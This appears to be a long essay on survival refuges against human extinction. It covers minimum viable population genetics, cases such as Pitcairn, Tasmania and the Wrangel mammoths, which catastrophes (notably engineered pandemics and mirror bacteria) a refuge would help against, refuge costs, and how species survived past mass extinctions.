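| Ne | Lost after 10 generations (about 250 years) | Lost after 40 generations (about 1,000 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18% | 55% |
| 50 | 10% | 33% |
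| 150 | 3% | 12% |
| 500 | 1% | 4% |

Jebari's 150 residents, most of them young adults, would have an Ne near 150 at first and would lose less than 1% of their genetic diversity in 60 years underground. How fast they grew afterwards would matter more. A group with an Ne of 50 that doubled every generation would lose 1% in the first generation, half a per cent in the second, and so on, for a total of about 2% however long it lasted. If its Ne instead stayed at 50 for 1,000 years, it would lose a third. Doubling takes about four surviving children per woman, which many farming societies have managed when land was plentiful.

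How much harm a given loss does is less certain. The share of diversity lost is also the group's average inbreeding, which geneticists write as F. Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook (2014), in *Genetics in conservation management*, calculated that five generations at an Ne of 50, which raise F to about 5%, would cut the fitness of a wild population by 26%. Fitness here means the number of surviving offspring. They used a figure of 12 "lethal equivalents" per animal, meaning that each animal carries enough harmful variants to cause 12 deaths if they all took effect. The surviving share is then

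e^(−12 × F / 2) = e^(−0.3) ≈ 0.74

Human data suggest a much smaller effect. The children of first cousins have an F of 6.25%, slightly more than in Frankham and colleagues' example, and about 3 or 4 more in every hundred die before adulthood than among other children. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the human one excludes reduced fertility and comes mostly from places with some medical care. Still, inbreeding at this level would harm a small group of survivors but probably not wipe them out.

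In simulations of endangered animals, the risk of extinction can depend heavily on the assumed harm from inbreeding. *The genetic status and rescue measure for a geographically isolated population*, a 2024 study of Amur tigers, found a 98% chance of extinction within 100 years assuming about six lethal equivalents per tiger, and an 86.5% chance of survival assuming no harm from inbreeding.

Natural selection can also remove harmful variants, a process called purging, because individuals with two copies tend to die young or fail to breed. *Genetic purging in captive endangered ungulates with extremely low effective population sizes* (López-Cortegano, Moreno and García-Dorado, 2021) reports evidence of purging in two captive gazelle herds with Ne values of 14 and 11, but none in a herd of Barbary sheep with an Ne of 4, where chance probably overwhelmed selection. Among human survivors, purging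 would mean that some children died.

### Fifty, five hundred or five thousand?

The best-known rule of thumb comes from the geneticist Ian Franklin, who proposed in 1980 that Ne should be at least 50 in the short term and 500 in the long term. Jamieson and Allendorf (2012), in *How does the 50/500 rule apply to MVPs?*, trace the two numbers to different sources. Animal breeders had noticed that selection could not offset the harm from inbreeding when inbreeding rose by 2 or 3% a generation. Franklin took 1% as a cautious limit, and since inbreeding rises by 1/(2Ne) a generation, that gives 50. The 500, which he calculated from the number of bristles on the abdomens of fruit flies, is the size at which new mutations replace genetic variation as fast as chance removes it.

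Frankham and colleagues propose doubling both numbers, to an effective population size (Ne) of 100 for the short term and at least 1,000 for the long term. They think conservationists should tolerate at most a 10% fall in fitness over five generations. Their theory gives an Ne of 142 for that limit, but they settled on 100 because the data are limited and the purging of harmful mutations might help a little. Converting these figures into numbers of people requires the ratio of Ne to headcount, which averages 0.1 to 0.2 across species. Humans have few offspring, and Jamieson and Allendorf report that such species tend to have higher ratios, in some cases above 0.3.

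| Rule | Ne | Headcount if Ne is a third of it | Headcount if Ne is a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin, short term | 50 | 150 | 500 |
| Frankham, short term | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Franklin, long term | 500 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| Frankham, long term | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |

Traill and colleagues argued that conservationists should aim for at least 5,000 adults whatever the species. Franklin's effective population of 500 implies the same number if the effective population is a tenth of the actual one. Traill and colleagues found it striking that a separate method, simulating the births, deaths and bad years of particular species, gave a similar figure. Published estimates from such simulations covered 212 species, and their median was 4,169 after adjustment to a common standard of 99% survival over 40 generations. They warned that managers who keep only a few hundred animals are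 in effect accepting even odds of losing them within a century.

Flather and colleagues rejected the idea that one minimum population size applies to all species. When they recalculated the uncertainty in one of the main data sets, which covered 102 species, the plausible range ran from 425 to 54,712. For 60% of the species, the range did not include 5,000. The statistical model behind the median of 4,169 explained only 6.3% of the variation between estimates. Flather and colleagues also argued that the cause of a decline often matters more than the size of the population, because steady killing by hunters or new predators will wipe out a species even if it starts with many thousands of individuals.

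Brook and Bradshaw (2011), in *Minimum viable population*, agreed that there is no magic number, though they and their colleagues still thought general targets necessary. Frankham and colleagues defend such targets because officials without one usually decide on political grounds. This argument is reasonable for a government with hundreds of threatened species and little data on any of them. It is weaker for a refuge, because we have plenty of data on human births and deaths, and people can store food, nurse the sick and choose partners with their descendants in mind.

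Jamieson and Allendorf object that the figure of 500 concerns a population's ability to adapt to new conditions over thousands of years, so falling below it doesn't mean a population is about to die out. They give the example of the South Island saddleback, a New Zealand songbird. In the early 1960s, rats reached the last island where it lived, and conservationists moved 36 birds to two islands without rats. There are now more than 2,000 saddlebacks. The mainland birds had been much more genetically diverse, but introduced predators had wiped them out decades earlier.

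### Estimates for space colonies

The most detailed estimates for humans come from researchers planning voyages to other stars, who ask how many people must set out for their descendants to arrive in good health.

| Estimate | People at the start | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Moore (2003) | 80–150 | A few centuries; travellers return to Earth and marry there |
| Smith (2014) | 14,000–44,000 | Several centuries; a severe catastrophe; about 10,000 breeding people at the end |
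| Marin and Beluffi (2018) | 98 | 6,300 years; strict rules on who has children and with whom |
| Salotti (2020) | 110 | A Mars settlement; enough working hours to stay alive; no genetics |
| Hein and colleagues | About 1,000 per village, 4,000 in all | Several centuries; a margin for bad luck |

The anthropologist John Moore based his model on how small bands of hunter-gatherers find partners. Every closed band in his simulations eventually died out, though larger ones lasted longer. A group of 80 to 150 could last for a voyage of a few centuries, and Moore expected the travellers to come home, where their descendants could marry into a population of billions. Survivors of a global catastrophe would have no such population to join. Hein and colleagues add that the real bands Moore studied were small but always had marriage ties to other groups, so their size understates the population they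 depended on.

Smith worked backwards from the population he wanted at the destination. He chose about 10,000 breeding people because that is roughly the long-run effective size of the human population, and he assumed that a catastrophe would strike on the way. But humanity's past size doesn't show that a smaller population would fail. In his own simulations, about 2,000 people could last for some centuries if they only had to find partners and replace deaths.

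The astrophysicist Frédéric Marin simulated populations of 150 and 14,000 people on a multigenerational spaceship. The group of 150 shrank to about 50 in 200 years and became badly inbred, while the group of 14,000 survived even a severe catastrophe. A year later, Marin and the physicist Camille Beluffi ran a simulation in which close relatives could not have children together. Couples could have three children on average until the ship held 500 people, and then had to wait for a vacancy. Under these rules, 98 founders were enough to sustain the population for more than six millennia.

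Marin and Beluffi call 98 a lower limit because the program leaves out mutation, selection and the random loss of gene variants. If 500 people have an Ne of about 170, the formula for diversity implies that they would lose about half of it through random loss in 6,300 years, or about 250 generations. Giving every couple the same number of children would roughly double their Ne and cut the loss to about 30%, but nobody knows whether a community could enforce such a rule for that long.

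Jean-Marc Salotti, an engineer in Bordeaux, estimated the minimum size of a Mars settlement from working hours rather than genetics. Settlers would need to make air, food, power, tools and buildings. Each person's workload falls as the group grows, because people can divide the jobs and share equipment such as a furnace or workshop. He calculated that the work becomes manageable at 110 people, but this figure depends on how long each job takes on Mars, which he had to guess.

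The estimates of 98 and 44,000 therefore differ mostly because they assume different hardships for the founders. Hein and colleagues, who include both Smith and Marin, conclude that a founding group in the low hundreds could work if couples were matched carefully, but would be precarious until the population had grown.

A refuge on Earth is an easier case than a starship if the land outside recovers, because the group can grow as soon as it comes out. The low estimates assume that everyone is in one place. Hanson, who used 100 as his reference point, thought many thousands might be needed if the survivors were scattered across the world and could not reach one another.

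### Small populations that lived, and some that did not

Writers on refuges often cite the settlement of the Americas and Polynesia as evidence that small groups can survive. Hanson says that about 70 people colonised each, and Matheny says fewer than 100. These figures come from genetic studies and are too low as headcounts. The American figure was an effective population size, so the real group probably numbered more than 200. Fagundes and colleagues (2018) examined more genes and put the effective size at about 250. The Polynesian figure counted only the women who settled New Zealand. With men and children, a group with 70 women would also have had at least 200 people, and a later estimate puts the number of women between 170 and 230.

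These cases suggest that a few hundred people with an empty country to settle can do very well. But the sample is biased, because groups that died out left no descendants for geneticists to study. One such group, the last people of Henderson Island, numbered at most a few dozen.

Pitcairn shows how small a successful group can be. The nine Bounty mutineers who settled there in 1790 brought six Polynesian men, about a dozen women and a baby. Within about ten years all but one of the men were dead, most of them killed by one another. Only six of the men, all mutineers, had left children, so with about a dozen women the effective population size (Ne) was at most 16 by the formula for unequal sexes. The community still grew to 35 people by 1808, when an American ship found it, and to 193 by 1856, when it moved to Norfolk Island because Pitcairn could no longer support it. Violence among the founders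 came closer to ending the settlement than inbreeding did. The settlers had fertile land, a mild climate and tools from the ship, and a few newcomers joined them in the 1820s.

The woolly mammoths of Wrangel Island, off northern Siberia, lasted much longer. Rising seas cut them off about 10,000 years ago. Dehasque and colleagues (2024) compared genomes from before and after the island was cut off and concluded that the herd shrank to at most eight breeding animals. It recovered to 200 to 300 within 20 generations and then survived for about 6,000 years. Selection removed the most harmful variants, but mildly harmful ones slowly accumulated. The herd died out about 4,000 years ago, apparently suddenly, and the researchers found no sign of a gradual genetic collapse. A disease, a fire or a run of bad weather may have killed the last animals, though poor genetic health could have made them more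 vulnerable.

Our ancestors may have survived a severe population bottleneck, but the evidence is disputed. Hu and colleagues (2023) analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people and estimated that our ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed there for some 117,000 years. Critics point out that the signal appears in African genomes but not in others, although all living people share those ancestors, and that other methods do not detect it. Deng, Nielsen and Song reanalysed the data and concluded that the bottleneck was probably a statistical artefact. Even if it was real, the estimate covers only people whose genes survive today, and others may have lived elsewhere at the same time. Survival at that size would also be weak evidence for a minimum of about 1,000, because a smaller population might have survived too.

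### Keeping skills alive

A group can have enough genetic diversity and still forget how to deliver a breech baby or make a plough. Suppose that survivors depend on 30 skills, and that each expert has a one in five chance of dying before training a successor. If each skill has one expert, the chance of losing at least one of them is

1 − 0.8^30 ≈ 99.9%

With three experts for each skill, the chance of losing all three is one in 125, and the chance of losing any of the 30 skills falls to about 21%. That requires 90 experts, so in a group of 100 almost everybody would need a speciality and would have to live long enough to teach it. These odds also assume that experts die independently, but an epidemic could kill several at once. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (2022) extends the idea of Ne to knowledge passed from one person to another. If everyone in a group learns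 a skill from the same two teachers, the group's effective size for that skill is close to two, however many pupils there are.

Hanson doubts that 100 people could run an industrial society, because industrial skills depend on scale. A nuclear engineer's knowledge, for example, would be almost useless in a village without the thousands of other specialists it relies on. He thinks 100 survivors might be too few even to farm, and might have to hunt and gather until their numbers grew. He argues that modern books would be of limited use to them because most of the knowledge in them depends on an economy that would no longer exist.

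He is probably right about industry but too pessimistic about farming. Pitcairn's founders fed themselves from gardens and livestock from the start. Hein and colleagues list estimates for early farming villages around the world, which averaged about 1,100 people. Several had fewer than 150, though they traded and intermarried with neighbours. A refuge could store seeds, hand tools and breeding animals, and its residents could practise farming with them before they needed to.

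The best-known case of lost technology is Tasmania. Rising seas separated it from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, leaving a few thousand people with no outside contact. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a much simpler toolkit than mainland Aboriginal people. They no longer made the bone tools their ancestors had used, and had stopped eating scaled fish several thousand years earlier. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that the small size of the population caused these losses. He reasoned that most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher and only a few surpass them. A small population has too few of these exceptional learners to make up for the rest, so the hardest skills decline until nobody has them.

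Derex and colleagues (2013) found some support for this in the laboratory. Groups of 2 to 16 people learned to design arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, and the larger groups were better at keeping the complicated designs. But Vaesen and colleagues (2016) argued that the archaeological record does not show a reliable link between population size and the complexity of tools. Climate, mobility and the food people hunt also affect which tools they make. The Tasmanians kept bone tools for thousands of years after they became isolated, and they may have given up fish because seals and shellfish provided more food for the effort.

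A few thousand Aboriginal Tasmanians lived without metal, crops or contact with outsiders for about 400 generations, until British colonists brought disease and killing in the nineteenth century. This is the best evidence that a population of that size can last on its own, though the Tasmanians had an island of more than 60,000 square kilometres and knew how to live on it.

Hanson estimated that 100 survivors could return to today's population and productivity within about 20,000 years if they grew as slowly as early farmers did. They would get through the most dangerous period much sooner. At a growth rate of 1% a year, less than a third of Pitcairn's, 100 people would become 1,000 in about 230 years and 10,000 in about 460.

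## Against which catastrophes would a refuge make the difference?

A purpose-built refuge would matter most in a pandemic engineered to kill as many people as possible. It might also help after a nuclear war or a large asteroid impact, but many people would probably survive those disasters outside one. In most of the other catastrophes researchers have proposed, a refuge would be unnecessary or useless.

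Beckstead reached a similar conclusion in 2015. He left aside how likely each catastrophe is and asked whether people in a refuge would survive it and could then help civilization recover in a way that survivors outside could not.

### Too destructive, too mild or too long

Some catastrophes would kill the people in refuges along with everyone else. Beckstead listed alien invasion, runaway AI, self-copying nanomachines that consume all living things, and a physics experiment that destroys the planet.

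Other catastrophes would leave so many survivors that nobody would need the refuge. Hanson counted earthquakes and hurricanes as possible threats to the species because he assumed that the pattern relating small disasters to large ones continues without limit. Beckstead replied that rock breaks before it can store enough energy for an earthquake much above magnitude 9.6. Chile had an earthquake of about that size in 1960, and it was far from a global catastrophe.

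A third group of catastrophes would damage the environment for so long that people in a refuge would have no habitable place to return to. Beckstead put climate change in this group, along with nearby supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, which could strip away much of the ozone layer. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review of possible causes, *Extinction of the human species* (2025), estimates that such stellar events happen once every 250 to 500 million years. Gamma-ray bursts may not belong in this group, because a burst lasts seconds or minutes and atmospheric models suggest that most of the ozone would return within about ten years. A well-stocked refuge might outlast that.

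### Sole survivors

The case for a refuge would be strongest if its residents were the only survivors. Beckstead found only two catastrophes that might leave no one else alive, an engineered pandemic and a cobalt bomb, and he thought the bomb implausible. He ruled out the immediate effects of an ordinary nuclear war. A 1979 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment had estimated that an all-out war would kill 35 to 77% of Americans and 20 to 40% of people in the Soviet Union within 30 days, and most of the world's people live elsewhere.

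He also doubted that a pandemic would leave a refuge as the only inhabited place, because someone would have to deliberately infect every remote community, including the hundred or so largely uncontacted peoples. There is some historical support for this view. Epidemics that arrived with Europeans killed about 90% of the Indigenous population of the Americas, by an estimate that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, but millions survived.

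### Food crises and social collapse

Beckstead thought refuges would help more if many people survived the initial catastrophe and then starved or lost their institutions. Even then, a refuge would hold only a tiny part of the remaining food. The world stores roughly 800 million tonnes of grain, enough to feed everyone for about five months at 240 kilograms per person per year, or 300 million people for eleven years. In a long famine, the danger is that people share the food so widely, or fight over it so destructively, that nobody has enough to last until the next good harvest.

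A secret refuge could keep its own stock out of a struggle over food. As Beckstead pointed out, an armed group that seized a grain store could also protect its food, and it would have far more to eat than the refuge.

A refuge would add very few people to the survivors of a social collapse. If one person in 10,000 survived, about 800,000 people would be alive, and a refuge of 150 would add 0.02%. The refuge could still help because its members would have food, tools and practised skills in one place and would already know how to work together, while the other survivors might be scattered strangers. Beckstead considered this and isolation during a famine the most promising uses of a refuge.

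### How long each danger lasts

A refuge must also last longer than the danger. For fallout, the standard rule is

R(t) = R₁ × t^(−1.2)

where R₁ is the radiation level one hour after the explosion and t is the time since then in hours. This is the tenfold fall for every sevenfold increase in age that makes a stay of two weeks so valuable. In the worst places two weeks would not be enough. Suppose the level after one hour is 10 sieverts an hour, about twice the dose that kills half the people who receive it all at once. Adding up the rule over time, a group that left its shelter after two weeks and lived in the open for a year would receive about 7.5 sieverts. It would have to stay inside for months or move to cleaner land.

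| Danger | How long it lasts | What could outlast it |
|---|---|---|
| Fallout | Two weeks in most places, months in the worst | Stocked bunkers; submarines |
| Soot from a large nuclear war | Worst cold for three or four years; about a decade to recover | Southern islands with working farms; a bunker with a decade of food |
| Winter after a 10-kilometre asteroid | Up to two years too dark for crops; cold for years or decades | Perhaps a sealed farm with its own reactor |
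| Pandemic that spreads only between people | Months to a few years | Islands with closed borders; stocked refuges |
| Cobalt fallout | About 60 years | Nothing yet built |
| Germ that persists in soil and dust | Decades, or no known end | Nothing, by waiting alone |

The figures for soot and asteroids come from climate models, which give different estimates of how much material would reach the upper atmosphere. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that one research team expects more than five billion deaths from a war between the United States and Russia, while another predicts much less soot and a milder outcome.

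Astronomers have traced the paths of about 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and the estimated chance of one hitting the Earth in the next century is one in 120,000.

### Why engineered pandemics are the strongest case

A disease that spreads only between people cannot reach a refuge whose occupants have no contact with outsiders. The refuge does not need blast-proof walls, and its farm can be outdoors if the site is remote. The danger ends if the disease runs out of people to infect, or sooner if scientists outside develop a vaccine. A refuge that stayed isolated for two or three years would outlast many conceivable pandemics.

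Experts disagree widely about how likely an extinction-level pandemic is. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or permanent collapse) from engineered pandemics at about one in 30 over a century. Other researchers whom ÓhÉigeartaigh cites consider extinction from engineered pandemics extremely unlikely but do not rule it out. They worry much less about natural pandemics, because to cause extinction a disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill nearly everyone it reached.

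Beckstead's objection that uncontacted peoples and submarine crews already provide this protection is partly right. But a submarine crew is mostly male, runs out of food within months and has to return to a port that may be infected. Uncontacted peoples stay safe only while outsiders leave them alone. A refuge like the one Jebari designed, with a mixed population and quarantine for newcomers, would do better on each of these points. Jebari also suggested storing fertilised eggs to widen the gene pool, and requiring a majority vote to open the doors, because residents with relatives outside might want to leave while it was still dangerous.

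### Mirror bacteria

Beckstead's list omits one possible biological catastrophe, one involving mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules could exist in either of two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove. All known life builds its proteins from one form and its DNA from sugars of one form. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms throughout.

In December 2024 a group of scientists called for a halt to research aimed at making mirror bacteria. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh's summary, they argued that the bacteria would probably escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that the organisms that normally eat bacteria could not keep them in check. The result could be lethal infections across much of the living world. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that a statement signed at a 2025 biotechnology conference opposed creating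 mirror life unless research convincingly showed it was safe. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium as a precaution.

Remoteness would give little protection, because the bacteria might spread through soil, dust and water. Islanders and uncontacted peoples could be as exposed as city dwellers. People in sealed, filtered spaces might then be the only survivors, a situation Beckstead had struggled to find.

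The proposed shelters are much simpler than a bunker. Fans push air through several high-grade filters into a plastic enclosure, raising the pressure slightly so that any leak blows outwards. Swiss shelters work on the same principle. David Vetter, an American boy born almost without an immune system, lived in similar sterile enclosures for 12 years.

The main proposal comes from the engineer Ulrik Horn. His earlier project, *Fønix*, started in Sweden in 2022 and aimed to build an all-round refuge against engineered pandemics. By December 2024, in *Last Line of Defense*, he had narrowed the plan to a first unit for up to four people, and estimated that large-scale production could bring the cost below $10,000 per person per year of protection. He recommended drawing water from old aquifers, which surface water can take more than a century to reach. Nobody appears to have announced a finished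 shelter by late 2026.

At that price, protecting 1,000 people would cost $10 million a year, and protecting all eight billion would cost $80 trillion, roughly two-thirds of the world's economic output. The shelters would protect only people, and a commenter on *Last Line of Defense* objected that mirror bacteria could still destroy the food supply. Stored grain could cover a few years, after which the occupants would need a sealed farm.

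*The four pillars* (2025), a plan by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads biosecurity work at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, aims to protect the whole population rather than only people in shelters. Swiss and Finnish shelters could hold only about 0.2% of the world's people, so he wants a guidebook that would let households turn rooms into clean spaces within two weeks, using filters, fans and disinfectant. Workers who run power stations, water supplies and hospitals would wear reusable respirators outside these rooms. Stockpiling 40 million respirators for the United States at $50 each would cost $2 billion.

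Both men say that staying indoors cannot be a permanent solution. Mirror bacteria might never go away, so somebody would have to develop medicines, resistant crops or some means of killing the bacteria. A group of 150 people could not do that alone, because it would take laboratories and factories with a working electricity supply. Snyder-Beattie's plan is meant to keep those running. If a germ persisted, a small isolated refuge would probably only postpone its residents' deaths, unless a larger society outside also survived.

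### Replies to Beckstead

Jebari's best argument for refuges is that they might also work against catastrophes that nobody has foreseen. Beckstead answered that almost all known catastrophes are too destructive, too mild or too long for a refuge to help, so unknown ones probably are too.

Mirror bacteria are a test of this exchange because neither man mentioned them. Jebari was right that the lists omitted a serious danger, and that sealed, permanently occupied refuges might protect people from it at first. But the danger may last indefinitely, which puts it in one of the groups where Beckstead expected refuges to fail. One example cannot show what other unforeseen dangers would be like, but it is a reason to doubt that researchers' lists are complete.

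Beckstead also considered only one catastrophe at a time, reasoning that two independent disasters would rarely coincide. But some disasters make others more likely, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks disease could most plausibly cause extinction in combination with something else. A nuclear war might leave laboratories unguarded and hospitals in ruins, and a pandemic could then reach survivors who were already starving. A refuge that would be unnecessary in either disaster alone might matter if both struck.

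Turchin and Green reply that even a one per cent gain in the odds of survival is worth considering. Few people would disagree if the gain were that large, but if refuges help in only a few rare catastrophes, it could be far below one per cent. Beckstead guessed that the same money would do more if governments spent it on biosecurity, nuclear security or ways to expand food production quickly. The $2 billion that Jebari used as a guide price for one refuge of 150 people would also buy respirators for those 40 million workers.

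A refuge might still be useful when many people outside it survive. Turchin and Green report that Jebari told a 2017 workshop that refuges could pass on culture and give scattered survivors a place to gather. Beckstead had already allowed for a similar role, citing the economic historian Joel Mokyr's argument that industrial technology grew out of unusual habits of science and craft in Europe and might otherwise never have appeared. If Mokyr is right, humanity could survive for millennia as hunter-gatherers without rebuilding industry, and a refuge that preserved scientific knowledge and practices would improve the chances of recovery.

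Baum and colleagues recommend keeping refuges secret because people outside could be dangerous after a catastrophe. In a later study of Covid-19, described by the Society for Risk Analysis, Baum and Adams found that a refuge can also support people outside during a pandemic, as China and Western Australia did by continuing to export. This benefit does not depend on the refuge's residents being the only people able to rebuild, so Beckstead's test does not cover it. But it requires a large, well-connected refuge, so a secret bunker could not provide it.

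### Who would pay?

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending on preventing disasters, even if future generations count for nothing. They make an exception for refuges, which they class as "pure longtermist goods" because refuges improve humanity's long-term prospects but do little for people alive today.

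Their own figures show how far short a refuge falls. They put the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people at 1.85% per decade, or about 5.4% over the 30 years that the reactor in Jebari's design would run. American agencies value saving one life at around $11.8 million. If a refuge saved all 150 residents in any such catastrophe, its expected benefit would be

0.054 × 150 × $11.8 million ≈ $96 million

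which is about a twentieth of its $2 billion price, before any running costs.

Shulman and Thornley would also count what people are willing to pay out of moral concern. American agencies have occasionally done this. The Justice Department, for example, considered how much people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges and similar projects.

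It is unclear whether people would agree to pay for refuges. In one survey, 23% of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when researchers prompted respondents to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when researchers asked them to imagine a much better future. The answers depended heavily on how researchers framed the question, and they don't show that anyone would choose a bunker over a vaccine programme.

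Shulman and Thornley list large, permanently isolated underground colonies among the measures that voters would reject as too costly. Jebari's proposal to draft people for about a year, like jurors, would be cheaper and easier on the residents, but it would still need voters' support.

### Where runaway AI fits

Beckstead discussed runaway AI in only two sentences, grouping it with alien invasion among the hostile forces that no refuge would survive. In his paragraph on long-lasting environmental damage, he added that several of the catastrophes he had called too destructive could also fit that category, but he did not say which.

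A refuge's secrecy and strong walls might help against a hostile runaway AI, but they would do little against one that was indifferent to human survival and kept changing the world outside. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes such an indifferent system as a possibility, one that causes extinction by altering the Earth's environment on a large scale.

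## Why did some species survive past mass extinctions?

Species have usually survived mass extinctions because some of their members already lived in a sheltered place and could eat food that did not depend on that year's sunlight. A refugium (plural refugia) is a natural area where species survive while conditions elsewhere kill them. Burrows, rivers, meltwater ponds and a basin in north-west China seem to have served as refugia. Many animal species with good shelter still died out.

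The table compares three ancient catastrophes with a volcanic eruption that people lived through.

| Episode | What killed | How fast it came | How long it lasted | Who came through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowball Earth, between 717 and 635 million years ago | Ice over nearly all the sea | Probably thousands of years or less | Two freezes, the longer about 57 million years | Microbes, algae and perhaps the first simple animals |
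| End of the Permian, 252 million years ago | Heat, and too little oxygen in the sea | Tens of thousands of years | About five million years | Some burrowing animals, many plants, sea life that could move |
| End of the Cretaceous, 66 million years ago | Intense heat, then darkness and cold | Hours | Hours of heat, up to two years of darkness, about 30 years of cold | Small land animals, river life, some birds |
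| Toba eruption, 74,000 years ago | Possibly cold and drought | Months | Probably a few years | Humans in Africa and probably India |

### An asteroid, hours of heat and years of darkness

The asteroid that ended the Cretaceous was 10 to 15 kilometres across and hit what is now Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula. Robertson, McKenna and colleagues argued in *Survival in the first hours of the Cenozoic* (2004) that land animals first had to survive a few hours of heat. The impact threw droplets of rock above the atmosphere, and as these fell back all over the world, they heated the upper air until it glowed. The ground received about 10 kilowatts of heat per square metre, compared with at most about 1.4 from full sunshine. Animals in the open would have died before the plants around them caught fire. But the air near the ground warmed by only about 10°C, so an animal under cover could still breathe.

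Soil and water both block this kind of heat. Robertson and colleagues calculated that the ground 10 centimetres down would take between 2 and 20 hours to warm by one degree. That is too optimistic, because they used a conductivity for soil that is lower than that of still air and about a hundredth of the usual value, which looks like a mix-up of units. With an ordinary value for dry soil, three hours of such heat would make the ground lethally hot at 10 centimetres but warm it by only a few degrees at half a metre. Many animals dig that deep, so burrowing could still have protected them.

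The fossils fit fairly well with the idea that shelter helped animals survive. Most crocodiles, turtles and amphibians, which could stay under water, survived. Only about four of the 19 kinds of turtle known from Montana disappeared. The surviving mammals were generally no bigger than rats. Living animals provide a rough check. In *Cool echidnas survive the fire*, Nowack, Cooper and Geiser (2016) tracked echidnas, burrowing mammals that lay eggs, through a deliberate burn in Australia. All but one of the echidnas in the burned area lived, and they stayed inactive during the fire.

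Scientists still dispute how intense the heat was away from the crater. *Assessing the Evidence for Extensive Wildfires at the Cretaceous-Tertiary Boundary* compared eight sites across North America and found less charcoal in the boundary rocks than is normal for the Cretaceous there, which is hard to reconcile with worldwide fires. A study led by Brandon Johnson, with Robertson among its authors, has since revived the idea. According to AGU's *Chicxulub impact dust set the dinosaurs' world on fire* (2026), Johnson's team calculated that a layer of fine dust would have trapped the heat from the falling droplets and made it 3.5 times stronger at the surface. Purdue University's *Dinosaur-killing asteroid also created a dust cloud that insulated Earth* puts the dose at 17 times what would certainly kill a person. Alfio Chiarenza, a palaeontologist who took no part in the work, told AGU that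 nobody has yet found a record of worldwide fires. People in an ordinary basement, well away from burning buildings, might have survived even the higher dose, but they would then have needed food.

At the end of the Cretaceous, dust, soot and sulphur blocked the Sun for months or years. *Darkness and body size shaped end-Cretaceous marine extinction patterns* (Ying, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) simulated the next hundred years in the ocean. In the model, the average sea surface temperature fell from 26.4°C to 12.3°C within three years and took about 30 years to recover. Photosynthesis in the sea dropped by 99.5%, and 78% of plankton types died out. In separate simulations, darkness alone caused most of these extinctions, mainly through starvation, while most types survived cold alone except near the poles.

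The plankton that survived needed little energy or had several ways of getting it. Types that could both photosynthesise and eat lost 69% of their number in the model, while ordinary animal plankton lost 84%. Only the smallest types survived, partly because Ying and colleagues' model counts a type as extinct when less than one individual's weight of it remains, which makes large types disappear sooner. But without that rule, the model did not match the fossils.

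### Eating the dead

On land, leaf litter and rotting wood still feed worms and insects when nothing is growing. Sheehan and Hansen (1986), in *Detritus feeding as a buffer to extinction*, noticed that dinosaurs and other groups that lost many species belonged to food chains based on living plants, while small insect-eating mammals, stream animals and sea-floor scavengers, which lost fewer species, belonged to food chains based on dead plants. *Fossil Worm Burrows Reveal Very Early Terrestrial Animal Activity* describes direct evidence of such a food supply at Mud Buttes in North Dakota, about 2,700 kilometres from the impact crater. Worms were burrowing there very soon after the impact, and surviving mammals and birds could have eaten them.

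Levinton (1996) objected in *Trophic group and the end-Cretaceous extinction* that most sea-floor animals that feed on debris need a continuing supply of it from the water above, so they should have gone hungry too. This objection is good for the deep sea but weaker for forests and rivers, where soil and dead wood hold enough organic matter to feed small animals for years.

Small animals also need less food. Food needs rise with roughly the three-quarter power of body weight, so the food that keeps one 60-kilogram person alive would keep about 120 animals of 100 grams each. A ruined landscape could therefore support a breeding population of rats when it could feed only one or two people. By the usual estimate, no land animal heavier than 5 to 10 kilograms survived the impact. *A new notosuchian crocodyliform from the Early Palaeocene of Patagonia* describes a possible exception, a 300-kilogram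 land-living relative of crocodiles from soon afterward. Its ancestors at the time of the impact probably weighed more than 10 kilograms, though its discoverers allow that they may have been small or partly aquatic. The discoverers suggest that the catastrophe was milder in the Southern Hemisphere, which also has the best islands for surviving a nuclear winter.

Small size alone was not enough. García-Girón, Chiarenza and colleagues (2022), in *Shifts in food webs and niche stability shaped survivorship and extinction*, point out that dinosaurs and early birds as small as some surviving mammals died out. They analysed more than 1,600 fossil finds from western North America and concluded that small land animals, including mammals, had been spreading into a wider range of habitats for millions of years before the impact, while dinosaurs had not. *Fruit-eating adaptations in a Late Cretaceous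 oviraptorosaur (Theropoda)* describes a dinosaur that died out despite weighing only about 12 kilograms. It probably ate the flesh of fruit, which is seasonal, rather than the seeds, which stay edible for longer.

Animals that depended on trees also did badly. *Early Evolution of Modern Birds Structured by Global Forest Collapse* (Field, Bercovici and colleagues) concluded that no tree-dwelling line of birds survived and that today's woodland birds descend from ground-dwellers. *Ecological selectivity and the evolution of mammalian substrate preference* (Hughes, Berv and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern in mammals, although the early relatives of primates seem to have stayed in the trees and survived. Both studies infer the habits of ancestors from those of living species, which is less secure evidence than fossils would be.

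### Five million years of heat

The end-Permian extinction was slower and killed more species. Volcanoes in Siberia released vast amounts of carbon dioxide, and tropical sea surfaces may have reached 40°C. *No mass extinction for land plants at the Permian–Triassic transition* puts the loss among marine invertebrates at 80 to 96% of species. Warm water holds less oxygen, and cold-blooded animals need more oxygen as they warm up. Penn and colleagues (2018) simulated both effects and found that together they could account for more than half the extinctions at sea.

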